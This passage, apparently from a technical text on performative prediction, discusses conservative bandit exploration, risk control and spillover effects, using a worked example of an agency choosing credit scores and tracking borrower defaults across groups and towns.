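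Wu and colleagues prove that the extra regret is at most of order K/(αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the average reward of the current option, and α is the share of that reward the company is willing to lose. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the agency's reward is one minus its loss, αμ₀ is 0.01, so the bound for two alternatives is of order 200 times a logarithm. This bound isn't useful for 10,000 borrowers, because total regret can't exceed 900 anyway. But the extra regret hardly grows with the number of borrowers, while a company that builds up its whole budget before experimenting multiplies its regret by about 1/(αμ₀).

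Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to rewards that are linear in unknown parameters. The score example fits because the agency's risk is linear in the two unknowns, the base repayment rate and the slope. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, the extra regret from being conservative stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs.

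These results depend on a budget that grows as more people are served. A fixed budget is much more restrictive. If the agency could never fall more than a total of 1 behind the stable score, it could give a score of 0 to only 12 borrowers before finding something better. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), any bandit algorithm that guarantees constant regret against one fixed choice has linear regret against other choices in the worst case.

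### When the harm outlasts the test

The budget calculation assumes that returning to the stable score restores its results at once. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this fails when actions have lasting effects, because returning to the baseline may not immediately add to the budget.

Suppose half of the remaining response arrives each round, as in the earlier example of a population with memory. If the agency publishes a score of 0 until repayment has settled at 30% and then returns to 0.4, repayment is 35% in the next round and 37.5% in the round after that. The agency's losses in these two rounds are 0.44 and 0.43. The first round after the test therefore uses more of the budget, the second leaves it unchanged, and only the third starts to rebuild it. An agency that used its whole budget on the test would break its limit in the first round after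 it stopped exploring.

Some harm may never fade. For example, a default can stay on a borrower's record for years and raise the cost of later loans. The basic definition of performative regret leaves out this lasting harm because it assumes that the population's data depend only on the currently deployed model.

### Risk control when people react

Recent work combines limits on risk with populations that respond to the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study a lender that automatically approves applicants whose predicted risk is below some cutoff and sends the rest to human reviewers. Its loss counts the applicants it approves automatically who then fail to repay. The lender starts by sending everyone to review, which has zero loss, and then relaxes the rule in steps:

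1. Collect data under the current rule.
2. Calculate the loss that each looser rule would have had on the same applicants.
3. Add one margin for sampling error and another for applicants' reactions, which is τ times the size of the change.
4. Move to the loosest rule whose total is within the limit, and stop once the moves become very small.

The second margin has the same purpose as the term εL_z‖θ − θ′‖ in the performative confidence bounds. If τ is large enough, with high probability every rule the lender uses is within the limit, and the final rule is close to that limit.

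Li and colleagues test the method in a simulation based on credit data from Kaggle. The simulated applicants can lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if this gets them approved. With 2,000 applicants per step and a limit of 0.3, the risk stays within the limit for large enough τ, as the theorem predicts. It also stays within the limit for some values of τ too small for the theorem to apply. However, Li and colleagues chose τ after measuring the strength of the reaction in their simulation, and a real lender would have to guess that strength before deploying anything.

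The theorem doesn't bound total regret, and the experimental results don't include the regret from the cautious early steps. The loss also leaves out the wait that review imposes on reliable applicants, so sending everyone to review counts as perfectly safe. The method looks for the least cautious rule that the limit allows, not the performative optimum.

They also extend the method to the average of the worst 10% of losses. The margin for people's reactions must then be ten times as large, so the steps are smaller. In the score example, a limit on this average would work badly for borrowers. At least 45% of them default under every score, so the worst 10% of losses all come from defaults. The agency's loss on each default is ½ + ½θ², which is lowest at a score of 0, the score with the most defaults.

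Related work limits the risk of policies that choose an action for each person. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. Its guarantee limits expected risk, averaged over the data that the method might see. An agency could meet a limit of 0.43 by ending up with a score of 0.6 half of the time and a score of 1 the other half, because the risks of those scores, 0.41 and 0.45, average 0.43.

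Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim to keep the risk within the limit with high probability in every round. They estimate the risk of every candidate policy, add a margin for the largest likely underestimate among them, and choose only from those still within the limit. The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and the method needs a known safe policy to fall back on. The method also assumes that the people who arrive don't change with the policy. This assumption allows for borrowers who respond to their own scores, but not for applicants who alter their records because they know how the agency calculates scores.

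All these methods limit expected loss, which is a poor guide to any one person's outcome. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead requires the realised cost to stay below a threshold with high probability. In the score example, this rule would be impossible to meet for single borrowers if the threshold were below 0.5, because every default costs the agency at least 0.5 and defaults are common under every score.

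### Harm that falls on one group

Under Chen and colleagues' count of people, a total regret of 10 could come from 1,000 people with a score of 0.4 or from 111 people with a score of 0.

A single total can also hide differences in how groups respond. Suppose half of the borrowers are in group A, whose repayment rate is 0.2 + 0.5θ, and half are in group B, whose rate is always 0.4. The overall rate is still 0.3 + 0.25θ, so the stable score, the optimal score and total regret are all the same as before. The groups fare very differently:

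| Score | Repayment in A | Repayment in B | Agency's loss on A | Agency's loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

If borrowers are assigned to the test at random, all the extra defaults under a score of 0 are in group A. Group A's repayment rate later rises when the agency switches to 0.6. Group B's rate doesn't change, but the agency's predictions for its members become less accurate. Regret would reflect only the average improvement of 0.01. To protect a group, the agency would have to limit that group's losses separately, and those limits would take longer to check because the group has fewer borrowers.

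### The harm of not exploring

Refusing to explore can also harm people. If the agency keeps the score at 0.4 for 10,000 borrowers, about 500 who would have repaid at 0.6 default, compared with the 17 extra defaults caused by testing a score of 0. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an algorithm has to explore to do well in the long run, but the possible losses may prevent it from exploring. The harm from not exploring is easy to overlook because it is spread over everyone, and no records show what would have happened under a better score.

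This is a strong argument for some exploration, but not for every test. With 1,000 borrowers, the test with both scores increases the agency's total loss. With more borrowers, it can reduce total loss and still do unnecessary harm, because an agency with good records from 0.4 can learn the slope without giving anyone a score of 0. The comparison also sets some people's defaults against other people's repayments. With 10,000 borrowers, the agency's total loss, including losses from the test, is about 57 lower than under the stable score, so the agency might be able to compensate the borrowers it tested, although the definition of regret doesn't require it to.

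### Trials on part of the population

The usual way to limit the harm is to test new models on a small share of people. If the agency gives half of its trial group a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, it can include up to 18% of borrowers in each round and keep that round's average risk at or below 0.43. The borrowers who get a score of 0 still have a risk of 0.50. Wu and colleagues note that small trials can also take too long to find the best option when the leading ones are close.

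A trial also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the model that person receives. Suppose lenders have a fixed amount of money, so that a higher score for one borrower leaves less for others. A borrower's chance of repaying rises by 0.35 per unit of their own score and falls by 0.1 per unit of everyone's average score. If everyone gets the same score, the net rise is the usual 0.25 per unit.

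In a small trial, almost all borrowers still have a score of 0.4. The agency sees 26% of borrowers repay at a score of 0 and 61% at a score of 1, and calculates that the best score is 0.87. When it gives this score to everyone, the risk is 0.428, which is higher than the risk at the stable score. Larger trials harm people who aren't in them. If half of the borrowers get a score of 1, the average score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and repayment among the other half falls by three percentage points.

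Spillover can also make a change look less useful than it is. If better terms for some borrowers help the local economy, a borrower's chance of repaying might rise by 0.15 per unit of their own score and by 0.1 per unit of the average score. A small trial would then lead the agency to choose 0.49, which is better than 0.4 but gives only about two thirds of the possible improvement.

The agency can avoid much of this by giving everyone in a town the same score, as long as lenders and borrowers mostly deal with people in their own town. But repayment rates also differ between towns for other reasons. Suppose there are only two towns, and the one given a score of 1 would have had a repayment rate three percentage points higher anyway. The agency then overestimates the slope and chooses 0.68. Adding more borrowers in the same two towns doesn't correct the error, so the agency needs many towns.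 The harm is also more concentrated, since a score of 0 in a town with 1,000 borrowers leads to about 100 extra defaults there.
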